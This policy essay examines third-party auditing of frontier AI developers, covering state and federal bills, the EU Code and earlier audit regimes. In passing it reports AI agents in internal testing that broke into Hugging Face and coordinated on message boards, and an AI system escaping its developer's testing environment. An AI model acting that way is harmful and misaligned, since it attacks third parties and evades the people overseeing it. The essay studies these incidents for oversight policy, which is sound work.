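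Their argument shows that audit bodies need public authority, but not that every developer must hire one. Their proposal would rely on rewards at first. Under a bill in Ohio, for example, a court would presume that a developer verified by a licensed body had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments could buy only from them. These rewards would attract a company that fears lawsuits, but would do less to persuade one that expects to win them or one that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway.

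### A compulsory audit before release

A proposal that circulated in 2026 would make audits compulsory for the largest developers. The government would set a safety standard, and an independent body would audit each frontier model against it before release. A regulator could block a model that failed. After release, the developer would have to report serious incidents.

To meet the standard, a developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a set limit. Someone first has to set that limit by deciding how bad a disaster it covers, how likely that disaster is allowed to be, and over what period. Opponents of mandates fear that legislators will guess wrong and leave a bad limit in force for years.

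Supporters reply that the law can state an outcome and leave the methods open, as limits on vehicle emissions do. Experts could also review the standard on a fixed schedule and loosen or tighten it. This would make a bad rule easier to correct, but a rule that states only an outcome gives the auditor a great deal of discretion. If the law forbids models that make a biological attack significantly more likely, the auditor still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Anthropic now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and admits that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

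Supporters also argue that regulators of aircraft and medicines set requirements before the science was mature, and that the requirements pushed companies to improve the science. This probably happened to some extent. But those regulators could learn from crashes and clinical trials, and AI auditors have no comparable record of catastrophes.

Timing is the main problem with the audit itself. Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that if the auditor waits for a careful laboratory trial, the model may be obsolete before she finishes, but she may learn very little from quick tests. One remedy is to let a single safety case cover a family of similar models, so that she closely examines only what has changed.

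An audit before release can also come too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, and a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months. A better trigger for the audit would be the model's first large-scale use, inside or outside the company. Anthropic's new risk reports already cover some internal models, so this is practical for at least one developer.

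The power to block a release is the most valuable part of the proposal, but also the most dangerous to get wrong. It would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping, since a developer could no longer gain by releasing a model that its rivals would have held back. But the law has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. If developers must prove safety, a cautious regulator could hold back useful models for a long time, whereas if the regulator must prove danger, most models of uncertain safety will be released.

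It makes sense to put the burden on developers for the few risks that could kill very large numbers of people, and on the regulator for the rest. Developers would then need a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal.

By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's own promise to pause put pressure on its staff to understate what a model could do. A legal power to block the model would put more pressure on them. Moving the decision to an auditor would help only if she can run her own tests and speak to the people who ran the company's, because otherwise the company would still control the evidence.

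Incident reporting is the cheapest part and the easiest to defend. It needs no agreed measure of safety, and it would give auditors some of the data they lack. Reporting fails when a company does not notice an incident or does not think it counts as one. A reporting duty would have exposed the OpenAI agents' message boards before the Hugging Face attack only if the company knew about them and the law clearly covered them.

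Mandates can also burden small companies, so the proposal starts with developers that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. That would cover about ten to twelve companies and spare start-ups and universities. But a smaller company can copy a leading model's abilities by training on its answers, or adapt a powerful model that someone else has published, so the law would need a second trigger based on what a model can do. Several of the companies covered are also Chinese, and an American regulator would have little power to audit their offices or computers.

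A high threshold weakens the objection that mandates favour incumbents, because incumbents pay for audits and their smallest rivals do not. But a company approaching the threshold would still face a sudden new cost, and incumbents would have had years to influence the standard. Regulators could reduce that influence by publishing the reasons for each change, along with any dissent from their own experts.

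### Why OpenAI and Anthropic have backed audit laws

Both companies endorsed the Illinois audit law, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. OpenAI has since backed the federal FRONTIER Act. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois law, arguing that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards.

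The charitable explanation is that the companies mean what they say about competition. A developer that wants to be careful but fears falling behind should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals. Anthropic's policy fits this explanation, because it states that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. Williams and Freund take the company at its word and conclude that it should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

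A sceptic would answer that the Illinois law requires very little, because developers write the frameworks that auditors will check them against. Some frameworks contain promises too vague to break, such as a statement that the company "may" ask for outside advice. Anthropic's rewrite shows how a developer can also turn a demanding promise into a recommendation, leaving a compliance auditor with no breach to report. Both companies already work with outside assessors, so an audit duty would probably be less of a burden to them than to a rival that has kept assessors out. A weak federal law could also replace stricter state ones.

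These motives can exist together, and the Trump administration's improvised limits on both companies' models gave them a practical reason to want written rules.

A company's support for a law is better evidence of its intentions when the law could stop it from doing something profitable. Of the two companies' federal proposals of June 2026, only Anthropic's would have let the government block a release. That would be an odd proposal from a company that wanted only lenient rules, although proposing the power was easier than complying with a block would be when a rival was about to launch.

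## What do current and proposed laws require?

Illinois is the only American state so far to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. California and New York make developers publish their safety plans and report accidents, but let them decide whether to hire one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require two kinds of audit and license the auditors for one of them, but Congress has not passed it.

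| | Which developers? | Is an outside check compulsory? | What does it test? | Who picks the checker? | Who approves the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Those training the largest models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No | – | – | – |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | No | – | – | – |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | None; the duties fall on auditors | No | Controls needed to comply with state law; IVOs must also be able to assess risk | The developer | The state registers auditors and designates IVOs |
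| **Illinois SB 315** | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes, yearly from January 2028 | Compliance | The developer | The auditor must have demonstrated competence |
| **FRONTIER Act, compliance audit** | Large ones, by revenue and AI spending | Yes, yearly | Compliance | The developer | The auditor must have demonstrated competence |
| **FRONTIER Act, assessment** | Very large ones, by revenue and AI spending | Yes, at least every six months | Adequacy | The developer, from licensed bodies | The US Commerce Department |
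| **EU Code of Practice** | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Yes, with exceptions | The model itself | The developer | The Code sets qualifications |

SB 813, AB 1405 and a pilot in Connecticut build audit capacity. The pilot allows for up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are audit bodies that a government licenses or designates. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law impose duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the American measures that would do both.

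### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

SB 53 is the modest successor to SB 1047, a broader AI bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write that critics objected to SB 1047's new liability for harm, its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers. SB 1047 also had a section on third-party audits, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 53 has none.

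Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, every three months by default, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model, report serious safety incidents, set up a channel for whistleblowers, and tell staff about their rights.

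The reasoning behind this design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed principles based on "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. The companies' different choices can inform later laws. Suppose one developer tests for biological risks every month and another tests only before a release. After a year or two of incident reports, legislators would have some basis for deciding which practice to require.

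None of the six duties in SB 53 gives officials or outside auditors access to a company to check what it has published. If a developer writes that it tested a model thoroughly, the state will mostly have to believe it unless an employee comes forward, so the whistleblower protections matter a great deal. The maximum penalty for a materially false statement about compliance is $1 million per violation.

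The definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the only clause that might have required OpenAI to report the attack is a separate one on models that deceive their developers.

Ziosi and colleagues say that, even with SB 53, California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

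### What became of SB 813's legal protection

California created its auditors a year later, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 passed after losing nearly all of its legal protection for developers. Older accounts may describe it as a failed bill or as a safe harbour.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the bill's successive versions. The bill began as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. Legislators then replaced the whole text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. The bill's treatment of lawsuits also changed between versions.

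1. In the first AI version, certification was an affirmative defence. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could defeat the lawsuit by proving that the model was certified at the time.
2. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one in the Ohio bill.
3. The next versions dropped the presumption along with certification, and proposed a state commission to designate IVOs.
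4. The enacted law gives that job to the Government Operations Agency. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The final wording helps developers much less and could even hurt them. It makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whether or not the developer passed. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, but the injured person could cite a warning in it that the developer ignored. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

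SB 813 now consists mainly of instructions to the agency, which must write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The agency is to consider grounds for suspension such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence.

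AB 1405 is stricter because, from 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, and may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company within the past year. Each report must state the audit's limits, the remedies for any faults, and whether the company followed its own safety standards.

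California therefore controls the quality of audits without creating much demand for them. According to Mondaq, Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027. In the order, he also asked a group of experts whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and whether the state could verify a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

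The group's recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would make the voluntary scheme mandatory. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the regulatory markets proposal, was one of the experts in the group. These are only recommendations, but they show how a state can build the institutions first and make testing mandatory afterwards.

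### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. That office could become a source of public expertise, but it will start without auditors' reports because the act doesn't require audits.

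Under Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, developers still write their own frameworks but must also undergo a yearly compliance audit. The law sets a fixed date for the first audits, whether or not enough auditors exist by then.

Connecticut's pilot resembles the California approach on a smaller scale. It allows no more than five IVOs, so officials could compare how they work before committing the state to any of them. Connecticut's governor also signed a broad AI law, SB 5, despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

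### The White House Accord and the EU Code

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it gives the auditor no legal right to see anything. It may still create some demand for auditors, since a company that publicly promised to hire one would find it embarrassing not to.

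The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but the AI Act legally requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply, and those that refuse must show it some other way. If a developer breaks the Act, the European Commission's AI Office can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

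The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to test their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it could not find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

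This is a sensible way to write a duty while evaluators are scarce, because the developer has to search for them and cannot treat a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. But a company could advertise terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that nobody suitable applied, so the AI Office would have to examine the terms as well as the outcome of the search.

After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to a version with few safeguards. The developer includes the evaluators' reports in its own report on the model to the AI Office. These evaluations cover only the model. The Code does not require an outside auditor to check whether the company as a whole follows its framework, so Illinois requires more in this respect.

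### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed of these measures. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below.

- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report when it deploys a model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
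- A *large* frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a compliance auditor every year.
- A *very large* one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed IVO.

Counting spending makes sense, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it earns much from it. But under the bill, a company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier. A lab that had spent $12 billion on research and sold almost nothing would stay in that tier and need neither a framework nor an audit. If it never released its model, it would have to do little more than report incidents. This is a serious gap, because a lab with no customers has no one outside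 who might notice a problem.

The Under Secretary for AI Security, a new position in the Commerce Department, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The proposed FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly than SB 53, counting any loss of control over a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said that an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week was exactly the kind of incident that should not stay secret, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

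### Two audits with different consequences

The bill separates the compliance audit from the adequacy assessment, which the Illinois law leaves out altogether.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **The question** | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Do the framework, management and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| **Access** | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | The same, including for continuous monitoring |
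| **Who sees the report first** | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| **What the public sees** | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same, and officials can challenge redactions |
| **After a bad report** | The government can sue the developer for breaking its framework | The developer must respond within 14 days, and the IVO then judges its response |

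The bill would make it illegal for a large developer not to follow its own framework, so a compliance audit could lead to legal penalties. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million. Under a voluntary framework, the same breach would damage only the developer's reputation.

A developer could still weaken its framework before the audit. Under this law, if Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, it would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for every framework and review them each year. The value of the compliance audit would depend on how demanding those requirements were.

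The assessment covers a company's internal use of its models as well as its products, and the IVO must keep it up to date. If new information invalidates a favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. This rule addresses Brundage and colleagues' worry that an accurate audit can become misleading within weeks.

But the bill does not require developers to wait for an assessment before releasing a model. A developer could release a major model and replace it in the six months between two reports. The IVO can report more often, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change.

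The bill is weakest on what happens after the IVO finds serious faults. The developer must say what it has done or intends to do, the IVO must say whether that is enough, and the government receives both answers. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but does not itself require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. Strong rules could make the assessment change what companies do, but if the rules are weak, a developer could publish an unfavourable opinion and carry on, unless the danger was so immediate that it justified an emergency order.

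### How much risk is acceptable?

The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

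One natural way to apply the definition is to compare expected values. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $100 billion, and sees a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. The expected loss is

$$0.01 \times \$5\ \text{trillion} = \$50\ \text{billion},$$

so the model passes. Another model with the same risk and expected benefits of only $20 billion fails.

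This avoids banning a very useful model because of a tiny risk. But the law would also allow more danger as models became more profitable or more useful, which is when developers would be most eager to release them. The IVO would have to predict the benefits of a product that nobody has used yet, and much of the evidence would come from the company selling it. The bill also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against money, or whether it matters that the people who benefit are often not the people at risk.

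The bill only partly settles the political question of how much danger to accept. It requires benefits to outweigh risks and leaves the rest to the IVOs and the Under Secretary. A fixed limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people, would be easier for the public to understand and for an auditor to apply consistently, but legislators would have to defend the number.

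### Getting and losing a licence

To become an IVO, an organisation would send the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

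The bill leaves testing methods to the IVOs, much as regulatory markets do. It also ties the licence to results. The Under Secretary must revoke it in any of these cases:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work;
- the IVO loses its independence from the industry;
- models that it verified turn out not to keep risk acceptable;
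- new technology makes its methods obsolete;
- it fails to meet its other obligations.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model fails if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems in writing. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable fault, which would make it harder to see which ones matter. Requiring an adequate remedy limits this tactic, because a vague warning would not protect the IVO.

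Revoking an IVO's licence when its methods become obsolete is a particularly good idea in a field that changes this fast. It would stop the IVO from relying on a test that was impressive three years earlier but is now out of date.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone can show wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Early versions of SB 813 would have given this protection to the developer instead of the auditor.

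The timetable mixes the institutions-first and mandate-first approaches. Compliance audits would begin about a year after the bill became law, but very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client, so companies would not be forced to hire assessors that don't exist. But an Under Secretary who was slow or unwilling to license IVOs could delay the duty or keep it from ever beginning. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, would at least report to Congress each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

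### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then stop or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its use inside the company. The Secretary could also act without a report from an IVO.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Courts could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but could not normally review a provisional one. A developer that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

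An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the Secretary chose otherwise. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

The bill also limits the government. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. If the Trump administration had justified its improvised limits on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by citing such a risk, they would have needed written reasons, a deadline and a route to appeal. An administration could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as export control.

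Every order must state what would end it, which is a good answer to Ball's complaint that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. But the Secretary could act without the agreement of the Under Secretary, who would have the technical staff. A Secretary could therefore ignore an IVO's warning, or stop a model that the government's own experts considered safe.

### What would happen to the state laws?

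As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

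The federal bill would probably preempt the Illinois audit duty and most of SB 53, although courts might have to decide whether "new" obligations include ones already in force. AB 1405 and SB 813 are more likely to survive, since they regulate auditors and impose no audit duty on developers. The bill doesn't delay preemption, so state duties could end up to a year before the federal ones replaced them. The federal adequacy assessments would start later still, but no state requires those yet.

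Trahan has since changed her mind about pre-emption. In July she praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". On 19 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, she released an outline in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build new AI with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

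LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original bill, and no action since the day they introduced it, when it was referred to two House committees. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, a member will have to introduce it again.

Democrats have enough seats in the new House to pass the new version alone. In the Senate they will have 56 seats, so they would probably need four Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The bill may lose some of that support because it makes federal law a floor, and technology companies wanted a national law largely to replace the state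 ones.

Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require an audit and the federal law would not, so the state law is stricter. For the largest developers the federal law is stricter, because Illinois doesn't require an assessment of whether their safeguards are good enough. If courts compared the laws as a whole, Illinois might lose its audit requirement. If they compared them requirement by requirement, the largest developers might have to satisfy two compliance auditors, one for each government.

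## What happens when a law demands audits before standards and auditors are ready?

Other governments have required audits of hiring software, medical devices and large online platforms before auditors were ready. Illinois is doing the same for frontier AI developers, with audits beginning in 2028. The earlier audits were less technical than an audit of a frontier developer would be, and they still had problems.

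### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

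The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one race or sex divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though someone might sue the employer under other discrimination laws.

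For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Suppose software ranks a thousand applicants and a recruiter skims the top fifty. The employer can conclude that the recruiter made the decision, publish nothing and tell nobody. Outsiders can't distinguish this employer from one that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

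The few published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that most tools are fair or that employers with bad results decided the law didn't cover them.

Enforcement made little difference. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible breaches in a review of 32 companies, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It also handled complaints badly, and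 job applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

The city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Yet the required ratios are simple enough to calculate that software can do much of the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program their audit firm built to do this. They had problems with the law's data requirements and choice of metrics, among other things. Automation makes audits cheap, but auditors have little reason to learn how to find new kinds of discrimination if the market is for cheap ratios.

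The coverage problem should be smaller in frontier AI, because a state can list the few companies its law covers and ask each for its audit report. The weak enforcement is a more worrying precedent. If a city agency struggled to notice missing documents, a state agency without technical staff would struggle far more to notice a poor audit of a frontier model.

### Europe's shortage of device certifiers

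The EU's Medical Device Regulation had a different problem. Manufacturers knew it covered them and applied for certificates, but there were too few certifiers to process the applications.

The certifiers, called notified bodies, are mostly private organisations that national authorities approve to assess riskier devices before sale. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, after a scandal over faulty breast implants. Existing devices needed new certificates, and the certifiers had to qualify again under tougher criteria. The reform therefore increased the work while reducing the number of organisations allowed to do it.

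Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), from the certifiers' trade association, gives the number of approved certifiers in each year.

| Year | Approved certifiers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 |
| 2021 | 25 |
| 2022 | 36 |
| 2023 | 42 |
| 2024 | 50 |

The new rules began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. By late 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire before the end of 2024, and open applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one, according to BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022).

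If the EU had kept to its timetable, hospitals could have lost devices that doctors and patients relied on. In March 2023 it extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers got the extra time only if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a certifier by that September, so they couldn't use the shortage of certifiers as an excuse for doing nothing. But devices approved under the weaker rules stayed on sale for years longer than legislators had intended.

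Certifiers have since become much more productive. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the total number of certificates issued rose from 5,727 to 11,292 in 2024. By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications for medical devices, and certifiers had approved 12,177 and refused 650, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis* (Chen, 2026) puts the October totals at 33,175 applications and 17,549 certificates. The gap between applications and certificates had shrunk only slightly, from about 16,300 to about 15,600. Not every application in the gap is still waiting, since companies can withdraw them.

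The number of certifiers also overstates how much work they can do. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that 41 members had issued 17,260 certificates in total, but the median member had issued only 68. An approved certifier may still be hiring or specialise in a few kinds of device.

The EU's experience supports part of the mandate-first argument, because the number of certifiers nearly tripled in four years once manufacturers needed them. But the certifiers arrived later than lawmakers assumed, and manufacturers responded partly by offering fewer products. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules.

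Legislators could be stricter about frontier AI than about medical devices, because a patient may urgently need a heart valve that is already on the market, while most customers can use last year's AI model for a few more months. Developers would still press hard for an extension, and a government with no auditors to offer them would find it difficult to refuse.

### The first audits of large platforms

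The EU's Digital Services Act required audits of companies that could easily afford them. Under Article 37, very large platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" about whether the company complied with its duties under the act (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). The auditor then gives one of three opinions, "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

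Large accounting firms did many of the first audits, whose reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right* (2025) also lists EY's audits of Google Search, YouTube and Pinterest. So companies covered by the mandate found auditors quickly, because the accounting firms already had thousands of staff who knew how to test a company's controls.

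Auditors had no agreed way to judge some of the duties. Article 38 is simple to check because it requires a platform to offer at least one version of its recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can open the app, find the option and test whether it works. But Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, which include harm to children's wellbeing and to public debate. Suppose a video platform shows teenagers 20 percent fewer videos about extreme dieting than a year ago. The auditor has no benchmark for deciding whether 20 percent is effective, or whether 60 percent would be reasonable.

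The Commission's detailed audit rules require platforms to give auditors any benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. These benchmarks help auditors start work, but can leave them judging a company by measures it chose. Auditors may then rely instead on evidence that is easier to check, such as whether the platform carried out a risk assessment and whether a senior manager approved it.

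*Beyond the Checkbox* compared how auditors dealt with the rules on recommendations, profiling of minors and advertising based on sensitive data. It found that their methods were inconsistent and that they assessed AI systems in little technical depth. It recommends that auditors simulate users and observe what the algorithms show these simulated users. That would produce much better evidence, although someone would still have to decide how much harmful content is too much.

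Under one sensible provision of the act, an auditor who can't examine something, or can't reach an opinion on it, must explain why in the report. A frontier AI law should copy this, because a published list of questions that auditors couldn't answer would show regulators where they need a standard. Without such a rule, auditors could give confident opinions based on very little evidence.

### How documents can replace safety

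Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) explains why audits drift towards paperwork. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, wrote about the spread of audits through British public life. Auditors often can't observe what people care about, such as how well a hospital treats its patients or a university teaches its students, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling quality instead. Managers then make the organisation easier to audit by producing targets, records and signatures. Staff spend more time on these and may start to treat them as the real work. A clean report reassures the public, though nobody has measured the quality of the care or the teaching.

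This can happen even when the audited organisation is honest. In the running example, a developer promises to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons. A good test depends on an imaginative tester trying unusual approaches for as long as it takes, which is hard to document. If auditors ask every year for things that are easier to record, such as a completed checklist, a risk committee's minutes and a signed release form, the developer will hire people who are good at producing them. The tester may also spend time writing up earlier tests instead of trying something new.

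*Working Law* (2016), by the Berkeley sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, describes how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not define it precisely. Employers wanted to show that they were complying, so they wrote equal opportunity policies, created grievance procedures and opened offices to run them. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these practices from one company to the next. Judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, and so the companies' own idea of compliance became part of the law.

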